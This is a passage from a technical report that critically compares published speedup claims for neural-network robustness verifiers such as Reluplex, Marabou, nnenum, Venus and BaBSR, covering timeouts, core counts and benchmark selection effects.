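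"Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks" calculates these ratios soundly. For each row, it takes whichever of its two methods, Fast-Lin or Fast-Lip, gave the better bound and compares its time with that of the best linear-programming bound. When Fast-Lip gave the better bound but took ten times longer than Fast-Lin, the paper uses Fast-Lip's time, which produced the figure of 33. The bounds were usually within about 10% of each other and at worst 35% apart, so each ratio compares the time taken to reach similar results. The paper also implements its own methods in Python and runs the linear programs with Gurobi, which if anything favours the baseline.

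### One row in full

The results for the three-layer network with a random target digit show how much the bounds improved with each increase in running time. The linear-programming method LP uses Fast-Lin to bound the hidden layers and one linear program to bound the output. LP-Full solves linear programs at every layer. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a misclassified image near the original, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the minimum distance to a misclassified image.

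| Method | Answer | Average size of change | Share of exact minimum | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | lower bound | 0.0142 | 21% | 5.23 ms |
| Fast-Lin | lower bound | 0.0229 | 34% | 6.12 ms |
| LP | lower bound | 0.0241 | 35% | 291 ms |
| LP-Full | lower bound | 0.0246 | 36% | 7.16 s |
| Reluplex | exact | 0.0682 | 100% | 11.6 h |
| Attack | upper bound | 0.0811 | 119% | not given |

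LP-Full took 1,170 times as long as Fast-Lin and certified a change only 7% larger. For most purposes that gain doesn't justify the extra time, so the speedup over LP-Full is a fair description of Fast-Lin's advantage.

Reluplex took 6.8 million times as long as Fast-Lin and certified an input change three times as large. Even the best linear program that relaxes the ReLUs closes very little of that gap in certified change, so a verifier has to branch to get from 36% to 100% of the exact value.

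### Speedups between tools that answer different questions

The speedup ratio of 6.8 million is hard to interpret because it compares methods that compute different quantities, an exact minimum and a certified bound. In the invented network from the Fast-Lin example, these values are 1.5 and 1.

| Largest change allowed | Fast-Lin | A complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | proves the image safe | proves the image safe |
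| 1.2 | unknown | proves the image safe |
| 1.6 | unknown | finds a counterexample |

A speedup on a single query makes sense only in the first row, where both tools answer the query. Reluplex's 11.6 hours cover a search for the exact minimum, and much of that time probably went on queries that Fast-Lin could not answer. When the change to the input is small, few ReLUs are undecided and Reluplex might finish quickly. Weng and colleagues did not report how long Reluplex took to certify the sizes of change that Fast-Lin certified, so the speedup on those queries is unknown, though it is likely to be far below 6.8 million.

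A speedup ratio also doesn't measure how loose the faster method's bound is. Zero is a valid lower bound on every minimum distortion, and it requires no computation. The paper includes a baseline whose bound can be close to zero. It multiplies together one number per layer, which measures how much that layer can stretch its input, and takes negligible time per image. On a three-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, this baseline was faster than Fast-Lin, but its lower bound was only 0.00007, compared with 0.022 for Fast-Lin.

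There is still a good case for publishing the comparison with Reluplex. Someone who needs a guarantee for thousands of images may be satisfied with a bound that is a third of the true minimum, and is then choosing between a method that takes milliseconds and one that takes hours. Fast-Lin also works on networks with more than 10,000 neurons, where no exact value is available. Weng and colleagues reported the gap between the bound and the true minimum next to the speedup in their abstract, so readers could judge the trade-off. The speedup becomes misleading mainly when later authors quote "10,000 times faster than Reluplex" without mentioning the gap.

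The gap they measured may not carry over to larger networks. In the same paper, they proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum change, where n is the number of neurons and the size of a change is summed over all pixels. A small gap therefore can't be assumed and has to be measured on each kind of network. Without an exact tool, the best available check is to compare the certified bound with the smallest change found by an attack. With a random target, the attack's change was 4.2 times Fast-Lin's bound on the two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, 6.7 times on the three-layer one and 16 times on the four-layer one. Weak attacks may explain some of the difference, but on the small networks the attack came within 4% and 19% of the exact minimum, which suggests that most of it comes from a loose bound.

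Tjeng and colleagues showed that exact verification can settle cases that an incomplete verifier leaves open, on a network of useful size. For the small convolutional network with certified training and ε = 0.1, an attack had found misclassified versions of 4.11% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and Kolter and Wong's incomplete verifier had certified all but 5.82%, which left 171 images without a verdict. MIPVerify found counterexamples for 27 of these and proved the other 144 safe, at an average of 3.5 seconds per image over the whole test set.

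Together, the attack and the incomplete verifier had settled about 98% of the images, leaving less than 2% for a complete verifier. MIPVerify effectively combines the two kinds of verifier, because it first solves the same linear program as Kolter and Wong's verifier and branches only if that fails. The useful comparison is therefore the share of images each tool settles at a fixed ε and the time it takes. Fast-Lin's published results cannot be compared with Reluplex's in this way because they give average distortions instead of verdicts at a fixed ε.

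The first common test of verifiers, by Bunel and colleagues, could not be used to check the claimed 10,000-fold speedup either. They left out methods based on over-approximation because these can end without a verdict, which kept their timings consistent.

Other developers of incomplete methods reported their progress as gains in precision, the share of true properties that a tool can prove. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) combined fast over-approximation with linear and mixed-integer programming. In the abstract, they claimed "significantly better precision" than existing verifiers but gave no speedup figure.

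## Marabou, star sets, nnenum and Venus: complete verifiers of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020, three research groups published four new complete verifiers. *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presented Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) presented a method that traces every linear piece of a network using shapes called star sets, implemented in the tool NNV. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) made that method faster in a new tool, nnenum. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presented Venus, which adds constraints between ReLUs to a mixed-integer program.

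All four papers use ACAS Xu, and their authors appear to have rerun the baselines instead of copying published times. The other conditions differ widely:

| | Marabou | Star sets | nnenum | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Reluplex, ReluVal, Planet | Reluplex, polyhedra | NNV, Marabou, Neurify | Marabou, Neurify, NSVerify |
| Query sets | ACAS Xu, CollisionDetection, TwinStream | ACAS Xu | ACAS Xu | ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
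| Number of queries | 180, 500, 81 | 17 | 180 | 172, 100, 100 |
| Timeout per query | 1 hour | 24 hours for Reluplex, 1 hour for polyhedra | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Cores for the new tool | 4 | 90 | 6 (12 threads) | 4 |
| Baseline times | rerun | rerun | rerun | rerun |
| Claimed speedup | no figure | 19 over Reluplex, more than 70 over polyhedra | more than 100 over NNV | at least 10 over competing methods |
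| Solved rate, new tool | not stated | 100% | 100% | 99%, 100%, 100% |
| Solved rate, baselines | not stated | Reluplex 100%, polyhedra 59% | Neurify 96%, Marabou 62%, NNV 50% | Neurify 97%, 65%, 76%; Marabou 91%, 0%, 0%; NSVerify 3%, 95%, 100% |

"Polyhedra" refers to an older method for tracing the pieces, and NSVerify is a plain mixed-integer verifier. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. The solved rates for nnenum's baselines come from counting the published times for each query.

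### Marabou

Marabou searches in the same way as Reluplex but has its own simplex solver, because translating the linear constraints for GLPK and back had slowed Reluplex down. It also uses ReluVal's formulas to tighten the bounds on each unit, whereas Reluplex examined one constraint at a time. Its divide-and-conquer mode gives a query a short time limit (5 seconds in the tests). If the query does not finish, Marabou splits the input region into four parts and gives each 7.5 seconds. It then splits any unfinished part again and gives each new part 11.25 seconds. The parts can run on separate cores, but splitting can save time even on one core because bounds are tighter on smaller regions.

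Katz, Huang and colleagues described Marabou as a significant improvement on Reluplex but gave no speedup figure. They plotted the two tools' times on 180 ACAS Xu queries, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Marabou used four cores, while Reluplex can use only one. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a paper on a later version, calls the first Marabou a "from-scratch re-implementation" of Reluplex. Any gap in the plot therefore reflects the combined effect of new code, a new LP solver, better bounds and extra cores, which the original paper does not separate.

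Marabou was generally slower than ReluVal on four cores but faster on average on 64. Marabou's developers attributed the four-core result to ReluVal's stronger reasoning about the network as a whole. On 64 cores, both tools solved every ACAS Xu query within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

Among the papers on these four verifiers, only Marabou's reused the CollisionDetection and TwinStream sets. It compares Marabou with Planet on them but leaves out ReluVal because of technical difficulties. Across these sets and ACAS Xu, it reports that Marabou generally outperformed Planet on four cores. That may reverse the CollisionDetection result in the 2017 draft by Bunel and colleagues, where Planet was the fastest tool. However, the Marabou paper plots both sets together and gives no totals or solved rates, so readers cannot rank the tools on each set. TwinStream would have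 been the more informative test, since branch and bound had done so badly on it.

### Star sets

A star set is a centre point c plus combinations of a few direction vectors:

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

The coefficients α must satisfy linear constraints. The verifier applies a layer's weights to c and the vectors and leaves the constraints unchanged. If a ReLU's input can take either sign, the verifier makes two copies of the star and adds one constraint to each, so that one copy holds the positive inputs and the other the negative ones. In the negative copy, it sets that unit's output to zero. The stars that reach the last layer describe the network's possible outputs exactly.

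In the toy query from the start of this report, the two hidden units receive s and −s, where s = x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4. Splitting the first ReLU at s = 0 also fixes the sign of the second ReLU's input. This leaves two stars, one with y = −s for positive s and one with y = s for negative s, so the exact range of y is −4 to 0. A network with n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ stars, but usually produces far fewer. For one property of ACAS Xu network 2-8, which has 300 ReLUs, Tran and colleagues obtained 421.

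If a property is false, the star-set method can find every input that violates it. It can also reuse the same stars to check other properties that cover the same input region, whereas Reluplex would have to start again for each property.

The claimed speedup of 19 is the arithmetic mean of the speedups on 17 queries. The ratio of total times is only 7.7, because one query on property 1 took three quarters of the new method's total time and had a speedup of 4. All 17 queries were UNSAT, so the test did not measure how fast the method finds counterexamples.

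The number of cores probably accounts for all of the lead. Tran and colleagues ran their method on 90 cores of an Amazon server, and for network 2-8 they also tried fewer. On one core, their method took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. Their method took 80 seconds on 10 cores and 31 seconds on 90. The extra cores made it 25 times faster on this query, which is more than its average speedup over Reluplex.

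The same paper claims that an incomplete version of the method, which uses Planet's triangles and never splits, was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex on a single core. It proved 16 of the 17 properties, and the average includes the one for which it returned "unknown". An even simpler method based on zonotopes was 12,734 times faster on average but returned "unknown" on 12 of the 17.

These 17 queries were probably easier than most. When Bak and colleagues ran the incomplete star method on all 180 queries, it proved only 68 of the 135 in which the property is true.

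### nnenum

nnenum traces the same pieces as NNV but spends less time on each. Most of that time goes on linear programs that determine whether a ReLU's input can be positive, negative or both. Bak and colleagues added several shortcuts:

- nnenum follows one star through to the output before starting on the next. With a ten-minute limit, this raised the number of solved queries from about 90 to about 120, mainly because it found counterexamples sooner.
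- It keeps one sample point in each star. If the point gives a ReLU a positive input, only the lower bound is in doubt, so one linear program is enough instead of two.
- It surrounds each star with a zonotope, whose bounds require only a sum. If those bounds already settle the sign, nnenum skips the linear program. With these changes it solved about 145 queries.
- After each split it shrinks the zonotope, again without a linear program.

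The nnenum verifier solved all 180 queries using 12 threads on a six-core laptop. Bak and colleagues described it as the first method to do so within ten minutes per query on a standard laptop. The time limit matters to this claim because Marabou and ReluVal had already solved all or nearly all of the queries with two hours and 64 cores.

The claim of "more than 100 times faster" refers to particular queries. On property 9, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576, a speedup of 143. Both tools explored 338,600 pieces, so the speedup came from less work per piece, the implementation and parallel running, not from a smaller search. NNV is written in Matlab, and the paper does not say how many threads it used. nnenum used GLPK, so its choice of LP solver did not give it an advantage over tools that use Gurobi.

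Property 9 also shows how much a method's implementation can affect how the method is judged. Neurify took 393 seconds, which was 32 times faster than NNV but more than four times slower than nnenum. Bak and colleagues pointed out that testing only the older implementation, NNV, would have led to the opposite conclusion about enumeration.

Neurify was faster on every property 1 query. That property requires an output to stay below 1,500, and on network 1-1, for example, the output never reaches 1. A very loose bound is therefore enough to prove the property, but an enumerator still has to trace every piece. In the toy query, interval arithmetic would prove y > −100 immediately, while the star method would still compute both stars. On property 2, Neurify timed out on seven queries that nnenum solved.

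Bak's team chose their shortcuts by testing them on the same 180 queries they then used to compare nnenum with other verifiers. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting but argued that the set was varied enough to be fairly general. They also considered enumeration the wrong approach for larger image networks, which have too many pieces. By 2021, nnenum combined enumeration with several levels of approximation, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

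### Venus

Venus looks for pairs of ReLUs in which the state of one determines the state of the other. Suppose x lies between −2 and 2, and two initially undecided ReLUs receive x − 1 and x + 1. If the first is active, x is at least 1, so the second must be active too. Venus adds a constraint that rules out the first being active while the second is inactive, which removes a quarter of the combinations the mixed-integer solver might try. More dependencies appear once the solver has fixed some ReLUs, so Venus repeats the analysis during the search, but only at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities because it takes time. Venus also splits the input region where this helps, and uses the "ideal" ReLU constraints described in the previous section.

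Botoeva and colleagues claimed speedups of at least one order of magnitude over competing methods. Their results table gives these ratios of total times:

| Baseline time ÷ Venus time | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 14.5 | 100.8 | 7.2 |
| Neurify | 21.2 | 101.7 | 1.2 |
| NSVerify | 4.5 | 8.0 | 30.8 |

Only five of the nine ratios reach 10, and in all five the baseline left queries unsolved. On MNIST, Neurify solved 65 queries in about 7 seconds total and ran out of memory on the other 35. Botoeva's team counted each failure as an hour, which accounts for 126,000 of Neurify's 126,007 seconds. If they had counted each as ten minutes, the ratio would have been 3.5 instead of 21.2.

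The method of counting also makes Marabou look better than Neurify on MNIST, with a ratio of 14.5 against 21.2, even though Marabou solved none of the queries. Each query set had an overall limit of 24 hours, which is exactly the total the table gives for Marabou. At an hour per query, Marabou probably attempted only about 24 of the 100 queries. Counting an hour for each of the 100 would have raised its ratio to 60.

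The results look different on the queries that the three best tools all solved:

| Total time on commonly solved queries (s) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 573 | 560 | 5,528 |
| Neurify | 7 | 778 | 2,555 |
| Third tool | 2,515 (NSVerify) | 3,460 (NSVerify) | 75,748 (Marabou) |

Neurify was 82 times faster than Venus on MNIST and twice as fast on ACAS Xu. This comparison favours Neurify, because it leaves out the queries Neurify could not solve. Venus solved more queries on every set, which is stronger evidence for Venus than any of the speed ratios.

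Venus also had more processes available than Neurify. On ACAS Xu, it ran two to split the input region and four to solve the resulting parts, while Neurify's thread setting was 2. Neurify may have run out of memory because all the tools ran on a four-core desktop with 16 GB, whereas Neurify's own tests used a machine with 256 GB.

The dependency analysis contributed only a small part of the speedup. Botoeva and colleagues switched it off for ACAS Xu, so those results do not test it. On MNIST, they compared variants of Venus with different features enabled. On the images that every variant solved, plain mixed-integer programming took 3,701 seconds, and adding only the dependency constraints reduced this to 2,503, a speedup of 1.5 times. Those constraints left the number of images solved at 98, while the "ideal" constraints raised it to 100.

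### Property 4 from 2017 to 2020

ACAS Xu property 4 appears in enough of these papers that its results can be followed over time. It requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when a slower aircraft is directly ahead and moving away. Tran and colleagues call it property 3, so a reader who matched properties by number across the papers would compare different queries.

Katz et al. and the ReluVal team published only totals for this property, over 42 networks. The star-set paper gives times for individual networks, including network 2-8, and the nnenum paper gives them for every network. The means below all use the same 42 networks.

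| Paper | Tool | Machine | Mean per network (s) | Network 2-8 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 | Reluplex | not stated | 297 | |
| ReluVal, 2018 | Reluplex | server, 1 core | 331 | |
| ReluVal, 2018 | ReluVal | same server, up to 16 threads | 10.5 | |
| Star sets, 2019 | Reluplex | Amazon server, 1 core | | 653 |
| Star sets, 2019 | NNV | Amazon server, 1 core | | 790 |
| Star sets, 2019 | NNV | Amazon server, 90 cores | | 31 |
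| nnenum, 2020 | NNV | laptop, threads not stated | 11 | 8 |
| nnenum, 2020 | Marabou | laptop, 12 workers | at least 135 | 43 |
| nnenum, 2020 | nnenum without shortcuts | laptop, 1 thread | 32 | 40 |
| nnenum, 2020 | nnenum | laptop, 1 thread | 3.3 | 3 |
| nnenum, 2020 | nnenum | laptop, 12 threads | 1.4 | 1 |
| nnenum, 2020 | Neurify | laptop | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Marabou's mean is a lower bound because it timed out on four of the networks.

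NNV's times on network 2-8 vary by a factor of about 100, from 790 seconds to 8. The number of cores explains the drop from 790 to 31. The drop from 31 seconds on 90 server cores to 8 on a laptop must have other causes. One is probably the version of the tool, since *NNV* (2020) states that it contains enhanced versions of the earlier star algorithms. The laptop's processor may also have been faster, and on a short query, starting work on 90 cores may take longer than the time they save.

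### Why speedups from different papers do not multiply

For network 2-8, multiplying speedups from the 2019 and 2020 papers gives a different result from dividing the run times directly, because NNV took 31 seconds in the first paper and 8 seconds in the second. NNV was 21 times faster than Reluplex in the 2019 paper (653 ÷ 31), and nnenum was 8 times faster than NNV in the 2020 paper (8 ÷ 1). Multiplying these makes nnenum 168 times faster than Reluplex, while dividing Reluplex's 653 seconds by nnenum's 1 second makes it 653 times faster.

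The two answers differ because NNV's time changed between the papers. Write b for the baseline's time, n for the newest tool's time, and m and m′ for the middle tool's times in the earlier and later paper. Then

(b / m) × (m′ / n) = (b / n) × (m′ / m)

The product equals b / n only if the middle tool took the same time in both papers. Here m′ / m is 8/31, so the product is about a quarter of the direct ratio. With NNV's one-core time from 2019, the product would be 6.6. Even the direct ratio of 653 is not a fair speedup, because it compares one core of a server with 12 threads on a laptop.

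Using the same times for the middle tool does not solve the problem if the speedups are arithmetic means. Take an invented case with two queries:

| Query | Tool A (s) | Tool B (s) | Tool C (s) | A ÷ B | B ÷ C | A ÷ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | | | | 50.5 | 50.5 | 100 |

Tool C is 100 times faster than tool A on both queries, but multiplying the two arithmetic means gives 2,550. The geometric means are both 10, and their product is the correct 100. Ratios of total times also multiply correctly when all the times come from the same runs.

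The published results for ReluVal and Neurify show the same error, although both papers use identical times for ReluVal, the middle tool. The weighted mean speedups of 216 and 20 multiply to 4,320, but Neurify's mean speedup over Reluplex is 1,570 when calculated directly. The ratios of total times, 8.5 and 9.2, multiply to 78, which is the correct overall ratio.

The papers also use different query sets. The speedup of 19 for star sets comes from 17 queries on properties 1, 3 and 4, while nnenum's speedup of 143 comes from property 9, so their product, about 2,700, is not the speedup on either set. On property 4 as a whole, nnenum was only 7.7 times faster than NNV.

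Dividing one claimed speedup by another is just as unreliable. Neurify's claimed speedup over Reluplex is 5,000 times and NNV's is 19 times, which would make Neurify about 260 times faster than NNV. When Bak and colleagues ran both on the same laptop, Neurify was 16 times faster over the 42 queries for property 4. On one property 3 query, for network 3-6, NNV finished in 7 seconds and Neurify took 151.

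## The 2020 benchmark suite and its successors

Speedups from separate papers can't be combined, so comparing the tools requires a common set of queries. In 2020 Bunel and colleagues published six sets totaling 2,996 queries. They kept CollisionDetection, ACAS Xu and PCAMNIST, restored TwinStream, which they had left out in 2018, and added two large sets of image queries. They also introduced BaBSR, which splits on ReLUs. The table shows which method did best on each set. MIPplanet is their mixed-integer baseline, and BaBSB is their input-splitting method from 2018.

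| Set | Queries | Networks | Timeout | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | two small hidden layers | 2 hours | Planet, Reluplex and MIPplanet |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 300 ReLUs | 2 hours | BaBSB |
| PCAMNIST | 27 | 2 to 7 layers of 10 to 100 units | 2 hours | BaBSR on easy queries, MIPplanet on hard ones |
| TwinStream | 81 | pairs of identical random networks | 2 hours | MIPplanet |
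| Reduced Robust MNIST | 1,200 | 1,226 ReLUs | 1 hour | BaBSR, except on the hardest queries |
| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 4,804 ReLUs | 1 hour | BaBSR |

No method won on every set. Bunel and colleagues did not run BaBSR on ACAS Xu or CollisionDetection, because on such small networks it is practical to compute tighter bounds than BaBSR does. BaBSR's results on images therefore do not show how it compares with Reluplex on ACAS Xu.

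### One network, several sizes of change

Both new networks classify handwritten digits. Each has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights all over the image, followed by two fully connected layers. Bunel and colleagues trained them with Kolter and Wong's certified method. For each query, the verifier must determine whether the predicted digit for a random test image can change when each pixel changes by up to ε. They used seven values of ε on each network, from 0.11 to 0.14 on the reduced one and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the larger, more robust one.

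Earlier tests on convolutional networks had mostly fixed ε, so the harder queries were usually those on bigger networks. This mixes two effects on running time. Network size determines how long each linear program takes, while ε strongly affects how many ReLUs are undecided, and so how many subproblems the verifier has to solve. Varying ε on one network changes the number of subproblems and leaves the time per linear program roughly constant.

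A larger ε can make a query easier, because counterexamples are often easy to find when ε is well above the smallest value at which one exists.

MIPVerify had averaged 3.5 seconds at ε = 0.1 on a certified network with 4,804 ReLUs. Queries on the new network of that size start at ε = 0.14, and many took far longer. A running time for "an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs" is therefore hard to interpret without the value of ε.

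The reduced network was built to give BaBSR's splitting rule a proper test. Each linear program takes 0.17 seconds on it, so one core can solve about 21,000 in an hour. On the larger network, the reported time is more than 2 seconds in one place and more than 5 in another, so one core can solve at most 1,800 or 720 in an hour. With so few splits, a verifier may run out of time before a good splitting rule makes much difference.

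### A misprinted margin in TwinStream

The output of a TwinStream network always equals its margin, so the margin determines how loose a bound can be and still prove the property. The 2020 paper lists the margins as 1e2 (100), 1 and 10. In the 2017 draft, Bunel and colleagues gave them as 0.01, 1 and 10, both in the table of data sets and in the discussion of the results. The rest of the description is the same in both papers, so 1e2 is almost certainly a misprint for 1e-2. The margins of 1, 10 and 100 given earlier for this set repeat that misprint.

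The difference matters for input splitting. In the invented twin network from the section on the first common test, a verifier that splits the inputs needs one bound at a margin of 10, 59 at 0.1 and 763 at 0.01. A third of the TwinStream queries are therefore much harder than they look in the printed table.

### How BaBSR chooses a split

To choose each split, BaBSB computes two quick bounds per input, which means 10 bounds for an aircraft network with five inputs but 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels. Testing both halves of a split on every undecided ReLU would also be slow, because each half needs its own backward pass through the network.

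BaBSR scores all the undecided ReLUs in one backward pass. It uses Kolter and Wong's formula, which gives each ReLU a weight w that measures how strongly the lower bound on the output depends on it. The weight is positive if a larger value from that ReLU lowers the output. For a ReLU with bias b and an input between l (negative) and u (positive), write

α = u / (u − l)  
h = −ul / (u − l)

Here h is the height of Planet's triangle at input 0. The score is the absolute value of

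min(αwb, (α − 1)wb) + h × max(w, 0)

The first term is the change in the bias term, taken from whichever of the two cases gains less. The second is the slack in the bound that disappears once the ReLU is fixed. Bunel and colleagues left out the effect of a split on other terms because they had found that these two usually dominate.

Suppose one ReLU has an input between −4 and 4 and a weight of 1, and another has an input between −1 and 1 and a weight of 3. If both biases are 0, the scores are 2 and 1.5, so BaBSR splits the first ReLU. If the first has a bias of 2, its score drops to 1 and BaBSR splits the second.

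The scores are less useful in the sparsest convolutional layer, where splitting rarely improved the bound. BaBSR therefore avoids that layer until the scores in the other layers are close to zero, then picks at random, with a preference for the other layers.

BaBSR also saves time on bounds. After each split, it updates the ranges of the hidden units with interval arithmetic and Kolter and Wong's formula, then solves one linear program for the output. It evaluates the real network at that program's solution, which may be a counterexample. The older reluBaB method recomputes every range with linear programs, up to 2,452 of them on the reduced network. At 0.17 seconds each, they would take about seven minutes per subproblem. This is an upper estimate, because the programs for early layers are smaller. BaBSR needs more subproblems than reluBaB, but it can still examine hundreds in the time reluBaB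 spends on one.

### Most verifiers failed the screening test

Running one method on all 2,200 image queries could take up to 92 days of processor time. Bunel and colleagues therefore started with the queries that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, gave the other methods the same limit, and dropped any method that did clearly worse.

Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB timed out on every query. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than MIPplanet. Only BaBSR did better than MIPplanet, and ERAN, the verifier from ETH Zurich, did about as well.

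If each timeout counts as 100 seconds, Neurify's speedup over Reluplex here is exactly 1, compared with the 5,000 claimed on the aircraft networks. Neurify had done far better on the MNIST queries of Botoeva and colleagues, which used different networks and perturbation sizes.

BaBSR, Planet and Reluplex all split on ReLUs and use fairly loose bounds, so Bunel and colleagues attributed BaBSR's lead to its splitting rule and its ability to stop early. But Planet and Reluplex used the slower LP solver, so the test does not isolate the effect of the splitting rule.

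### Full results on the image queries

The three remaining methods then ran on all 2,200 queries with a one-hour limit. On the reduced network, BaBSR was well ahead of MIPplanet on easy queries, but the gap narrowed as the queries got harder. MIPplanet slightly overtook it on the hardest ones, which were mostly queries where the property is true. ERAN came third.

On the larger network, BaBSR beat MIPplanet at every level of difficulty, especially on SAT queries. ERAN also beat MIPplanet. Bunel and colleagues published these results as cactus plots without listing the times, so readers can see how the methods rank but can't calculate exact speedups.

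They suggested that BaBSR loses ground on long searches because its scores become less accurate after many splits. On the larger network, a search reaches the time limit long before that happens. Results in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) partly test this idea. Lu and Kumar trained a second neural network to choose the splits and ran it on an MNIST network with the same layout as the reduced one. The mean time fell from 878 seconds with BaBSR to 547 with the learned rule, compared with 411 for MIPplanet. Better splits closed most but not all of the gap with MIPplanet, so the scores are probably only part of the reason BaBSR is slower.

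Network size may matter more. MIPplanet timed out on 99% of the queries on Lu and Kumar's MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, and on 83% of those on a deeper network with 5,196. Lu and Kumar concluded that commercial mixed-integer solvers could be the best choice for small networks.

MIPplanet also performed best on TwinStream, where highly correlated ReLUs made BaBSR's scores ineffective and reluBaB spent too long computing bounds. A variant called BaBSRL, which uses linear programs to tighten the bounds of one layer after each split, did better than BaBSR and reluBaB. Bunel and colleagues expected it to suit large networks with highly correlated layers but did not test it on any.

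### How fair the design was

Screening with MIPplanet's times could have excluded a tool that is good at queries that are hard for MIPplanet. It did not favour BaBSR over MIPplanet, because both then ran on every query, including those not used in the screening. The four tools that solved nothing would probably have done badly even with an hour. Reluplex had taken hours per image on MNIST networks with only a few dozen ReLUs. BaBSB solved some queries in 100 seconds but was never run with the longer limit, so it is less clear how it would have done.

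ERAN ran on one core, like every other method, with its developers' suggested settings, including a 10-second limit on the mixed-integer programs it solves along the way. Using the suggested settings is a reasonable way to test someone else's tool. But Bunel and colleagues noted that ERAN is mainly an incomplete verifier, so those settings may not be the best for its complete mode, and they reported no runs with other settings.

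On the image queries, MIPplanet used the same loose bounds on hidden units that BaBSR computes, instead of the tighter ones it normally gets from linear programs. The 2020 paper gives two reasons for this: the tighter bounds take a long time to compute on large networks, and using the same bounds makes the comparison fair. The second reason is debatable, because loose bounds had made mixed-integer solvers much slower on ACAS Xu, and a user wants to know how fast each method is with the bounds that suit it best.

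Lu and Kumar provide some evidence that this choice did little harm. They compared MIPplanet with MIPVerify, which does more computation to tighten its bounds, on 100 random queries about a network that classifies colour photographs. MIPplanet averaged 1,732 seconds to MIPVerify's 2,737 and was faster on 78 of the queries, apparently because computing tighter bounds took more time than it saved. But ERAN's lead over MIPplanet on the larger MNIST network may come from tighter bounds, as Bunel and colleagues themselves suggested.

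The same people designed the benchmark and the method that did best on its largest sets. They chose the networks, the values of ε and the time limit, and they built the reduced network specifically to evaluate BaBSR's splitting rule. But there is little sign that they picked queries to suit BaBSR. They chose the images at random, fixed the values of ε in advance, and released the code and data. They also reported that MIPplanet overtook BaBSR on the reduced network's hardest queries, and they restored TwinStream, where their own methods did badly.

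### Lu and Kumar's CIFAR-10 queries

Lu was joint first author of the 2020 study, and Kumar was a co-author. For their own paper, they switched from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and trained three robust convolutional networks.

| Network | Convolutional layers | ReLUs | Queries | Mean time per linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3,172 | 1,666 | 1.1 s |
| Wide | 2 | 6,244 | 300 | 4.9 s |
| Deep | 4 | 6,756 | 250 | 9.6 s |

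Each query tests whether the network can score one randomly chosen wrong label above the correct one. This test is narrower than the one in the Robust MNIST sets, where any wrong digit counts.

Lu and Kumar wanted to imitate strong branching, a rule that tries out the possible splits and keeps the best. It needs few splits but takes a long time over each. On the base network, a typical subproblem has 1,300 undecided ReLUs, and testing 140 of them took about 200 seconds. They trained a graph neural network on such decisions. It takes the structure of the network being verified as input and can choose a split in 0.02 seconds. An online version keeps learning during a run. If a chosen split improves the bound too little, the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps the better of the two.

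They claimed that this roughly halved both the number of splits and the running time compared with BaBSR. That claim leaves out the time needed for training, which included collecting about 24,000 examples. At 200 seconds each, the examples would take around 55 days of processor time. BaBSR also beat the network trained on CIFAR-10 on all 20 MNIST queries, so the training does not carry over to every kind of image.

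### What happens when one solver's running time selects the queries

Lu and Kumar chose ε for each image by running BaBSR repeatedly, with a limit of one hour on the base network and two hours on the others. They kept only values at which BaBSR proved the property or timed out. Then they sorted the queries on the base network into easy (BaBSR took under 800 seconds), medium (800 to 2,400) and hard (over 2,400).

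This gives a good supply of difficult queries, but it can create speedups between tools that are equally fast. Take an invented case with four queries:

| Query | Tool A (s) | Tool B (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each tool takes 6,200 seconds in total. If the experimenter keeps only the queries on which A needed more than 2,400 seconds, A takes 6,000 seconds and B takes 3,100, so B appears 1.9 times faster. On the queries that A solved in under 800 seconds, A appears 15.5 times faster.

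Lu and Kumar's results have a similar pattern. The times below are means in seconds, and "learned" is the online version of their method.

| Queries | BaBSR | MIPplanet | Learned | MIPplanet ÷ BaBSR | BaBSR ÷ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 545 | 1,499 | 209 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Base, medium | 1,370 | 2,241 | 556 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Base, hard | 3,128 | 2,251 | 1,369 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Wide | 4,137 | 5,855 | 2,179 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
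| Deep | 4,016 | 5,426 | 2,220 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

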